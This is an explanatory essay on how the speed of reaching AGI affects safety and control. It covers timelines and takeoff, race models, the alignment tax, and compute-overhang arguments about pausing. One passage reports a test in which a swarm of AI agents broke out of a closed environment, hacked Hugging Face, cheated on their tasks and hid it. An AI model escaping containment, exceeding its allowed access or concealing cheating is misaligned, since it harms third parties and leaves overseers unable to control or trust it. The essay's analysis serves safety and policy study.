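# How the speed of reaching AGI, and the way it learns, affect safety and control

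## What does it mean to reach AGI too fast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and in 2026 the heads of the leading ones began to warn that the technology was advancing too quickly. "Too quickly" means faster than researchers are learning how to make AI systems safe. The worry is that a dangerous system will arrive before anyone knows how to handle it.

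Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Alignment means getting an AI to have the aims and values its makers intend. Controllability is people's ability to understand, correct, limit or stop an AI, whatever its aims. An AI can have one property without the other. An AI with excellent values that nobody could switch off would be aligned but not controllable. An AI with bad aims might do little harm while confined to a sealed computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control."

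The safety margin is how far the ability to make systems safe exceeds the danger they could pose at a given time. A chatbot that can only write a few plausible paragraphs poses little danger, so even crude safety methods leave a margin. The same methods may leave none for a system that can break into computer networks. The margin shrinks whenever the danger grows faster than the ability to make systems safe, so rapid progress would be fine if safety work moved faster still. Nobody has a unit for either quantity, so the margin is only an aid to thinking.

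### Timeline and takeoff

The timeline is the time from now until AGI. The takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A short timeline does not imply a short takeoff, though people often confuse the two. In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord called a takeoff fast if it lasted days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasted years or decades.

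In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra contrasts two scenarios that start from the same point. In both, by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, robots, spacecraft and other physical technology. In the fast scenario, AI also takes over AI research, and each system helps design a better one. This loop runs entirely in software, so superintelligence arrives within months, say by December 2028. In the slow scenario, the loop also requires machines to automate the physical work behind AI, such as making chips, so superintelligence doesn't arrive until, say, 2033.

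Both histories have the same timeline, but people have half a year in the fast one to study the first human-level systems, find their faults and agree on rules, compared with about five years in the slow one. Speed also changes the stakes between countries. Cotra points out that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a centuries-long lead in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else.

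The example holds the date of AGI fixed for clarity, but Cotra acknowledges that a world with a slow takeoff would probably also reach AGI later. Estimates also depend on how forecasters define AGI. A forecaster who counts a weaker system as AGI gets a shorter timeline and a longer takeoff from the same course of events. Many skeptics expect no takeoff at all. They think automated research would speed up science modestly, or just keep it going at its old pace.

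A takeoff can also be smooth or sudden, which describes its shape more than its length. In a smooth takeoff, each system is only somewhat better than the one before, so lessons from the old system have a fair chance of applying to the new one, while in a sudden takeoff capability jumps. A fast takeoff may still be smooth. In Cotra's fast history, the abilities of AI systems climb steeply but without a break, although people outside the AI companies would see little change in physical technology and then an enormous amount at once. A long takeoff could also contain a jump, for instance if a new training method suddenly made use of a large stock of existing computing power (a "compute overhang"). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that a short timeline with a slow takeoff is the safest combination.

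### How current systems learn, and how others might

Today's leading systems are mostly based on large language models. A language model is a network of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine its output. In pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text and have it predict what comes next. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Bengio and colleagues describe training runs that use billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Pre-training is imitation learning, since the model learns to produce what people would produce.

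Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The reward may reflect human judgments of which answers are better. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code runs. Training on text gives the model examples of how people do things, but a reward indicates only whether the outcome counted as good, so the model may reach that outcome in a way no person would have chosen.

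Reinforcement learning also helps models to reason in writing, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model that didn't reason first answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the ones that fitted badly, and chose the coffee bean. Bengio and colleagues also found that, since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from this later stage of training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size.

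A learning paradigm is a way of acquiring abilities, such as imitation or trial and error. Researchers are pursuing other paradigms. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, whereas a person keeps learning all day, from far less material, guided by inborn drives. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) surveys attempts to build AGI on other foundations, including systems that combine learning with explicit symbols and rules, and lists learning from limited data among the goals. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason better. Such plans include continual learning, in which a system keeps changing while it is in use. The researcher Steven Byrnes uses the term "brain-like AGI" for a future AI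 built on the brain's main learning principles.

### Whether AGI is already here

The AI systems of late 2026 are very capable. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at the big AI companies. In September, OpenAI published a proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, put it into a form that a computer can check and verified it.

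Astra's release also prompted claims that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a research association, noted that neither gave a definition or a test. It compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed, none of which is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra's results on other tests were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical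 work at a computer's command line.

How much those gaps matter depends on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten abilities, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with that same zero and full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90%. These scores predate Astra and cannot settle the argument about it, but they show how a model can be better than most people at mathematics and still fail a test of AGI.

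Others reject this way of measuring. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful sense, so it is a poor yardstick, and that the speed of adapting to new tasks would be a better one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were clumsy but general, so on that view AGI arrived with them several years ago. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, had been using Astra and disagreed, saying that it did nothing Goertzel couldn't have done alone, though it worked faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

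Forecasts have the same problem. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters, polled in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Some of the 23-year gap must come from different expectations about technology, but a large part probably comes from the panel's much stricter target.

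The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who believes that AGI is here must also believe that the timeline has ended and the takeoff has begun.

### From theory to a call for slower progress

None of this was pressing around 2014, when people who worried about AI argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as twenty years. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, defined takeoff as the passage from AGI to superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed that people had discussed at length which takeoff speed was more likely but had said less about which was better. They favored a slow takeoff, partly because safety researchers did not yet know what kind of system they would face and might be working on the wrong problem.

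In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

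By the summer of 2026, AI models were no longer weak. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents cheated on their assigned tasks and hid it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though it did not demand one.

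On September 12, Amodei called for slower progress, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the Hugging Face attack could recur on a far larger scale. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced their support within nine hours. They endorsed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI improves without stopping all progress. Martin attributes the preference for pacing over a pause to fatalism in the industry, where many assume that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually build it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to begin without waiting for the government. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026),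 which proposes principles for legislation.

All these appeals rest on the assumption that reaching AGI quickly leaves people less able to make it safe and control it. Is that true, and at which stages does extra time help? The appeals deal less with whether the answer depends on how the system learns. Cotton-Barratt and Ord touched on this in 2014 when they considered neuromorphic AGI, which is modeled on the brain. They expected it to be harder to understand and control than a system with a clearer internal structure, but thought its obscurity might also make it slower to improve itself, and so less likely to produce a fast takeoff. Would an AI leave its makers more time, or better means of control, if it learned from human text, from reward, or as people do?

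## Why would faster development leave less room for safety?

The basic argument is that safety work takes time, and a dangerous capability may arrive before the work is finished. Adding people can't always speed it up, because some steps can't begin until others have ended. Few people would dispute these points in general terms, but people disagree about how long the work takes and how soon a dangerous capability will arrive.

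Carlsmith (2026) names three "security factors" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but does not write on its behalf in this essay.

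Excellent tests do little good if a company can't hold back a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that much of today's safety research loses its value in a race for this reason. Tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden aims mainly help developers decide when to stop. Methods for containing an untrustworthy AI work only up to some level of ability, so someone has to keep the AI below that level.

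Faster development weakens all three factors. Researchers have less time to make progress, testers have less time with each model, and developers racing a rival are less willing to stop. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research eventually, but adds that the amount of time they had would still matter. Carlsmith says that opponents of restraint must either deny that fast development could destroy humanity in any realistic scenario, or accept that their position in such scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die." Carlsmith mainly asks for "building the brakes", so that slowing down is an option if stronger evidence of danger appears.

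### Work that more people cannot speed up

Suppose a safety program needs six years of work from its present staff. Half of the work can be divided among more people, and the other half has to be done in sequence. Doubling the staff cuts the divisible half from three years to a year and a half, but the sequential half still takes three, so the program takes four and a half years. If the dangerous capability arrives in four years, the program finishes six months too late. Tripling the staff would finish the work just in time, but no amount of hiring could finish it in less than three years.

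If the capability had been due in five years, the doubled staff would have finished with six months to spare. So a company that brings the date forward by a year does harm that it can't undo by hiring a few more safety researchers.

*A note about differential technological development*, a LessWrong post, disputes the claim that researchers can justify advancing AI capabilities if their work advances alignment even more. In its example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves only 24, too few to finish those pieces. The loss is fatal even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done in exchange.

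Those numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real sequential share, which matters a great deal. If only a tenth of the six-year program were sequential, doubling the staff would finish it in 3.3 years, before the four-year deadline. One reader of the post objected that its examples of sequential work came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can do much more in parallel, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. Another replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem because nobody knew how to do it even in principle, but that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody worked that out.

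Some of the preparation happens outside research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislatures need time to debate laws, rival governments to reach agreements, and institutions to adapt. Better AI might help a little, but it can't speed these processes up at will. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to discuss what is happening.

AI research has sequential steps too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what would happen if AI took over the research that improves AI. The need to do some of that research in sequence could slow the resulting explosion of progress, prevent it or have no effect, depending on how severe the constraint is. Sequential steps could therefore delay dangerous AI as well as the safety research meant to protect against it. The argument against speed is strongest if safety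 needs new ideas that take years to mature while AGI needs mostly larger versions of existing systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that faster development gives safety researchers less time with each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of development, a better system replaces each one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their work. Other things being equal, they will know less about safety at any given level of capability than they would have at the slower pace. This argument responds to the common claim that faster progress also helps safety researchers, because they need advanced models to study.

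### How competition uses up the time

A developer that stops to finish its safety work may lose to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

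Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 80% for five teams.

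If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader adjusts its safety to its lead. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. At that point the second team has nothing to gain by cutting its own safety further. With two teams and μ = 1, the lead averages only a third, so at full enmity the chance of disaster is 67%. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take larger risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

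| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

In every case the most capable team wins, just as it would have if all the teams had chosen total safety, so the cuts in safety increase the danger without changing who wins.

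More teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, meaning skill counts for much more than skimping on precautions. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. A higher μ makes every version of the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favoring technical approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks. This is one way the choice of learning paradigm could affect safety before anyone builds AGI.

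The model's finding that information makes a race more dangerous depends on the teams choosing once and never reacting to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, an all-out race is unstable because a firm would do better by slowing down, and both firms can keep to a slower pace. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

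In one example from this middle range, both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secret progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, teams use information only to judge how much risk to take, whereas these firms also use it to detect when a rival stops pacing.

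The number of competitors also matters in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

Experiments give some support to the idea that competition itself makes people cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. In one such game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move costs money and takes a company one step forward, while an unsafe move takes it one and a half steps but adds to the chance that it will lose everything at the end. A failure ruins only the company that took the risk, so the game leaves out the possibility that one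 developer's mistake could harm everyone.

### The argument for racing anyway

Some people accept that an AI race is dangerous and still want their country to win it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their reasoning from four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
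- Some rival is racing already or probably will.

Supporters add that earlier AGI would bring benefits such as cures for diseases earlier. They also expect AI to speed up its own development, so even a small lead could become decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as a table of payoffs, then revise the payoffs to reflect their objections to it. They intend only the order of the numbers to be meaningful.

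| What happens | Payoff to a country, according to supporters of racing | Payoff after the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the supporters' numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

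Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race because AGI carries several separate dangers. Even perfectly aligned AGI could help a tyrant take over the world, provoke a rival into a preventive war, or gradually make so many decisions that people lose their influence. A race leaves less time to deal with these dangers.

A country may gain less from racing alone because a decisive advantage may be hard to get. It might need to be many generations ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centers before it got that far ahead. If AI improved itself explosively, the leading country might lose control of its own systems.

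Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce several of the dangers at once. The argument depends on this change. With only the other two revisions, racing would never be the worse choice, because a country would get 3 whether or not it raced against a rival that held back, and would do better by racing against a rival that raced. With the third revision, holding back is best as long as the other country does the same, so the problem becomes whether each country can trust the other to hold back.

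Even on the revised numbers, a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic. They argue that a country may cause the race it fears by starting to race. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI yet. In October 2026, after President Trump had declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

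Even the winner of a race may not stay ahead for long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety for such a brief advantage. But a small lead also gives the leader little time to pause for safety work before its rival catches up.

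### Would a greater danger stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that countries might keep racing even if the possible disaster were very bad, because a country that waits would suffer from its rival's disaster anyway.

Tan's model has two players. The one that deploys AGI first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are:

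- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to deploy first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The disaster term (1 − π)D is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so this happens once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). But deployment is worth the risk in itself only when the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

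Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the investment costs 1, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each player loses 10 in a disaster. The players will race once the prize is worth 2, although deployment isn't worthwhile until it is worth 12. At a prize of 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each would rather lead. If each player lost 100 in a disaster instead, deployment wouldn't be worthwhile until the prize reached 102, but the players would still race from 2.

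Players are more willing to race when each trusts its own safety standards more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. With the other numbers unchanged, each would race even for a prize worth nothing, to stop the rival from deploying first. The more a player fears disaster, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan sees this kind of reasoning in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified their companies' work.

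Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to race. By Tan's formula, guaranteeing the follower about 45% of the prize in the original example would raise the threshold value for racing from 2 to 22. Deployment also becomes worthwhile for the two players together at 22.

Tan's argument is weakest in how it sets the follower's payoff, which assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at once. At a prize of 6, neither player would lose anything if both held back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they model countries deciding whether to start a race, and that once a race is under way, each side must expect the other to go ahead. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk restrains firms that are already competing, because each can see and respond to what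 the other does. So whether greater danger would stop a race depends largely on whether a country that slows down can expect its rival to notice and do the same.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Tan, a developer gives up speed to gain safety. Tan calls this loss of speed an "alignment tax", a common term. But some safety work makes a product better. Training a chatbot on human judgments of its answers can make it better behaved and more useful, and customers want agents that won't delete their files. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 model, one reader suggested that developers would need some safety just to make their systems effective in the real world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also concludes that competition need not always reduce safety, since reliable systems bring benefits and the law can make developers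 pay for harm.

Abiri extends this to regulation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies report smoother development when rules are well designed. However, much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental rules. A carmaker can design a cleaner engine and go on selling cars, but a safety rule for AI might require a company to delay the release of a finished model for months.

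Competition tends to encourage the safety work that customers notice and pay for. It gives developers much less reason to guard against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people, or to delay a model that seems to work well. Race models fit these cases better than they fit everyday reliability.

Safety work that improves products may also shorten the time left for other safety work. One commenter on the LessWrong post about sequential research noted that many methods for helping people supervise advanced AI also make the AI more capable when they work well.

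## Could moving faster now make the later stages safer?

In 2023, Sam Altman wrote that a short timeline to AGI with a slow takeoff would be the safest combination. He preferred a short timeline because developers would find it easier to coordinate, and because the takeoff would probably be slower if there were "less of a compute overhang." The LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes the passage.

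The argument has three steps:

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one.
2. The takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI arrives soon.
3. Time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some of the earlier time to get more of the later.

Altman set out this view in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which focuses mostly on the benefits of gradual change. A gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass laws. Developers could learn from weaker systems instead of having only one chance to get things right. They could also use AI to help people check the work of more complex models, which is more likely to succeed if each generation resembles the last. Some people doubt that a gradual transition is safer, because it also gives more companies time to catch up, and competition may push them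 to release unsafe systems.

Supporters of the argument admit a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better, but they doubt anyone can have both. In 2023 only a handful of companies, nearly all of them Western, could train the most capable models. Most of them at least acknowledged the dangers, and they needed so much computing power that they could hardly work in secret. After a long delay there might be more developers, in more countries, with less interest in safety. They would also have far more computing power available, so progress could be abrupt once they used it.

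Supporters of moving faster now think time will be more valuable later, because they expect safety researchers to learn most from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Lawmakers also tend to respond to problems they can already see.

### How a compute overhang shortens a takeoff

Suppose developers stop training larger models for two years, but factories keep making chips and the stock of computing power doubles every six months. At the end of the pause, there is 16 times as much computing power as at the start. Developers can then skip several intermediate models and train a much larger one, so nobody will have had the chance to study the models in between.

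*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a model for calculating the effect. In the model, a lab's research speed depends on how good its current AI is at research and on the square root of its computing power, so quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed. The takeoff begins with an AI that can automate software engineering, ends with one that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work, and lasts 18 months at full speed.

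If computing power doubles every six months, the speed of research at any given level of capability doubles every year. A takeoff that starts after a pause of p months therefore lasts T months, where:

2^(p/12) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

The right side represents the research needed to complete the takeoff. The left side represents the same research done from a later start with more computing power. The formula gives these results:

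| Length of pause | Computing power at the restart | Length of takeoff | Takeoff time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | none |
| 6 months | 2× | 14.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 1 year | 4× | 11.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months | 11.5 months |

Every pause still delays the end of the takeoff, but the two-year pause delays it by only about a year. These figures apply if the pause doesn't slow chip production and if, once they restart, developers put the usual half of their computing power into making AI more capable.

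An overhang makes a fast takeoff possible, but developers could choose not to use the extra computing power for speed. Gan points out that after a one-year pause, a lab could follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. Competing developers would still be tempted to move faster.

### When the exchange is worth making

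Suppose a six-month pause now would shorten the takeoff by three months. The pause would reduce safety overall if a month during the takeoff is worth more than twice as much for safety as a month now, and improve it if a takeoff month is worth less than that.

In general, a pause of p months that shortens the later stage by q months is worthwhile if a later month is worth less than p/q earlier months. Conversely, a company that gives up p months now to gain q months later makes a good trade only if a later month is worth more than p/q earlier months. In the table above, the break-even ratio p/q is about 1.7 for the six-month pause and 2.1 for the two-year pause.

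Whether a pause does harm depends largely on how much of the lost progress developers later make up. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two extremes. If progress resumes at its old rate, the pause takes no time away from later stages. If developers catch up completely, the later stages lose as much time as the pause added, and the pause does harm whenever later time is worth more than earlier time. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between these extremes. How much more a later month is worth is a separate question, which Nick Bostrom and others have tried to model.

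### Objections to the argument

An early AGI might have the larger overhang. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that companies were spending far less on training than they could have. If AGI had arrived then, governments and investors could have invested heavily in it, and its computing power would have jumped. Another participant thought Altman meant instead that after a ten-year delay, chips would be so cheap that AGI might run on a laptop. Both are possible, and an early arrival makes the jump in spending more likely and AGI on a laptop less likely.

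Better software can also make existing hardware more capable. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives an example from chess. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the modern program Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimates the overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. If the first AGI is as inefficient as the early chess programs, it could improve very quickly without new hardware, whenever it arrives.

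*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* combines spending, hardware and software in one calculation. Takeoff begins when their total contribution reaches a fixed level. If developers get there mainly by spending more, their software will be less advanced, so more software improvements will remain for AI to find. AI can make those improvements much faster than anyone can build factories. A larger training run also requires a larger computer, which can then run more copies of the finished model as researchers.

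In the model, if developers use up their room for extra spending three times as fast before the takeoff, the takeoff's maximum speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computing power a year. The post describes these figures as illustrative. Nearly all of the increase comes from the extra copies, and without them the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28.

Pausing software research has a similar effect, since money and hardware must then contribute more. The model therefore supports Altman's worry about pauses but weakens the case for reaching AGI sooner by spending more. The exception is when timelines are long enough that companies would reach their spending limit before the takeoff anyway. Reaching it early would then give researchers more time with strong models without speeding up the takeoff. One commenter objected that the model understates the benefit of spending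 early because it treats the limit as fixed, when growing chip production keeps raising it.

Altman's argument also depends on a guess about what the last obstacle to AGI will be. If it is a lack of computing power, using more as it becomes available should keep progress smooth. But if it is the lack of a new learning method, developers may already have more than enough chips when they find one, and progress could jump suddenly no matter how fast they had moved before.

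A company also can't simply choose a slow takeoff. It can bring AGI forward by working faster, but the speed of the takeoff depends mostly on the technology. One defender of the argument answered with invented probabilities. If a fast takeoff is unavoidable and alignment is hard, humanity's chance of survival might be 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, speeding up might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely would then favor speeding up, because the average chance of survival would be 25% rather than 3%. But that result comes almost entirely from the 50%, and nobody has shown that speeding up would help anywhere near that much.

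### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses often led to sudden catch-up growth, the history of technology should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and unusually rapid growth followed once the interruption ended. It covered several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of them recording costs and production over time.

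The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years. It still didn't quite reach its old trend, and another pause followed.

Growth in the capacity of optical cables paused and then fully recovered, but the pause was technical, because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, looked like a promising case because industry in general became much more efficient in those years. AI Impacts found no usable figures for the cost of making alcohol, but people drank less after the ban than before it. Another possible case, raised in the LessWrong discussion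 of the study, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, is the US navy between the world wars. However, the other great powers' navies show no such pattern, and a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt in 1975, and researchers have never fully regained their earlier freedom. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and it takes customers from the firms that make the technology's components. AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI would more likely progress at its old rate or a slower one.

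The study covers several hundred graphs but describes only a few technologies that an outside event held back and then released, and only those can show an overhang. AI may also be unusual. A reader of AI Impacts argued that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper even if the most advanced AI work stops.

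*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post, disputes that last point. It argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, so companies would invest less in developing and making them, and fewer people would enter the field. One commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing power. Better algorithms would add at least another factor of 64, and doubling budgets each year would add a factor of 8. The first training run after the pause would then be effectively about 32,000 times as large.

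The calculation assumes that companies would keep investing as much as they would without a pause. That seems unlikely if governments stopped nearly all AI research for years, but much more plausible if they banned only the largest training runs, because customers would still want chips to run existing models and researchers could still improve the algorithms. The narrower ban, which is easier to agree on, may therefore create a larger overhang than a halt to nearly all research.

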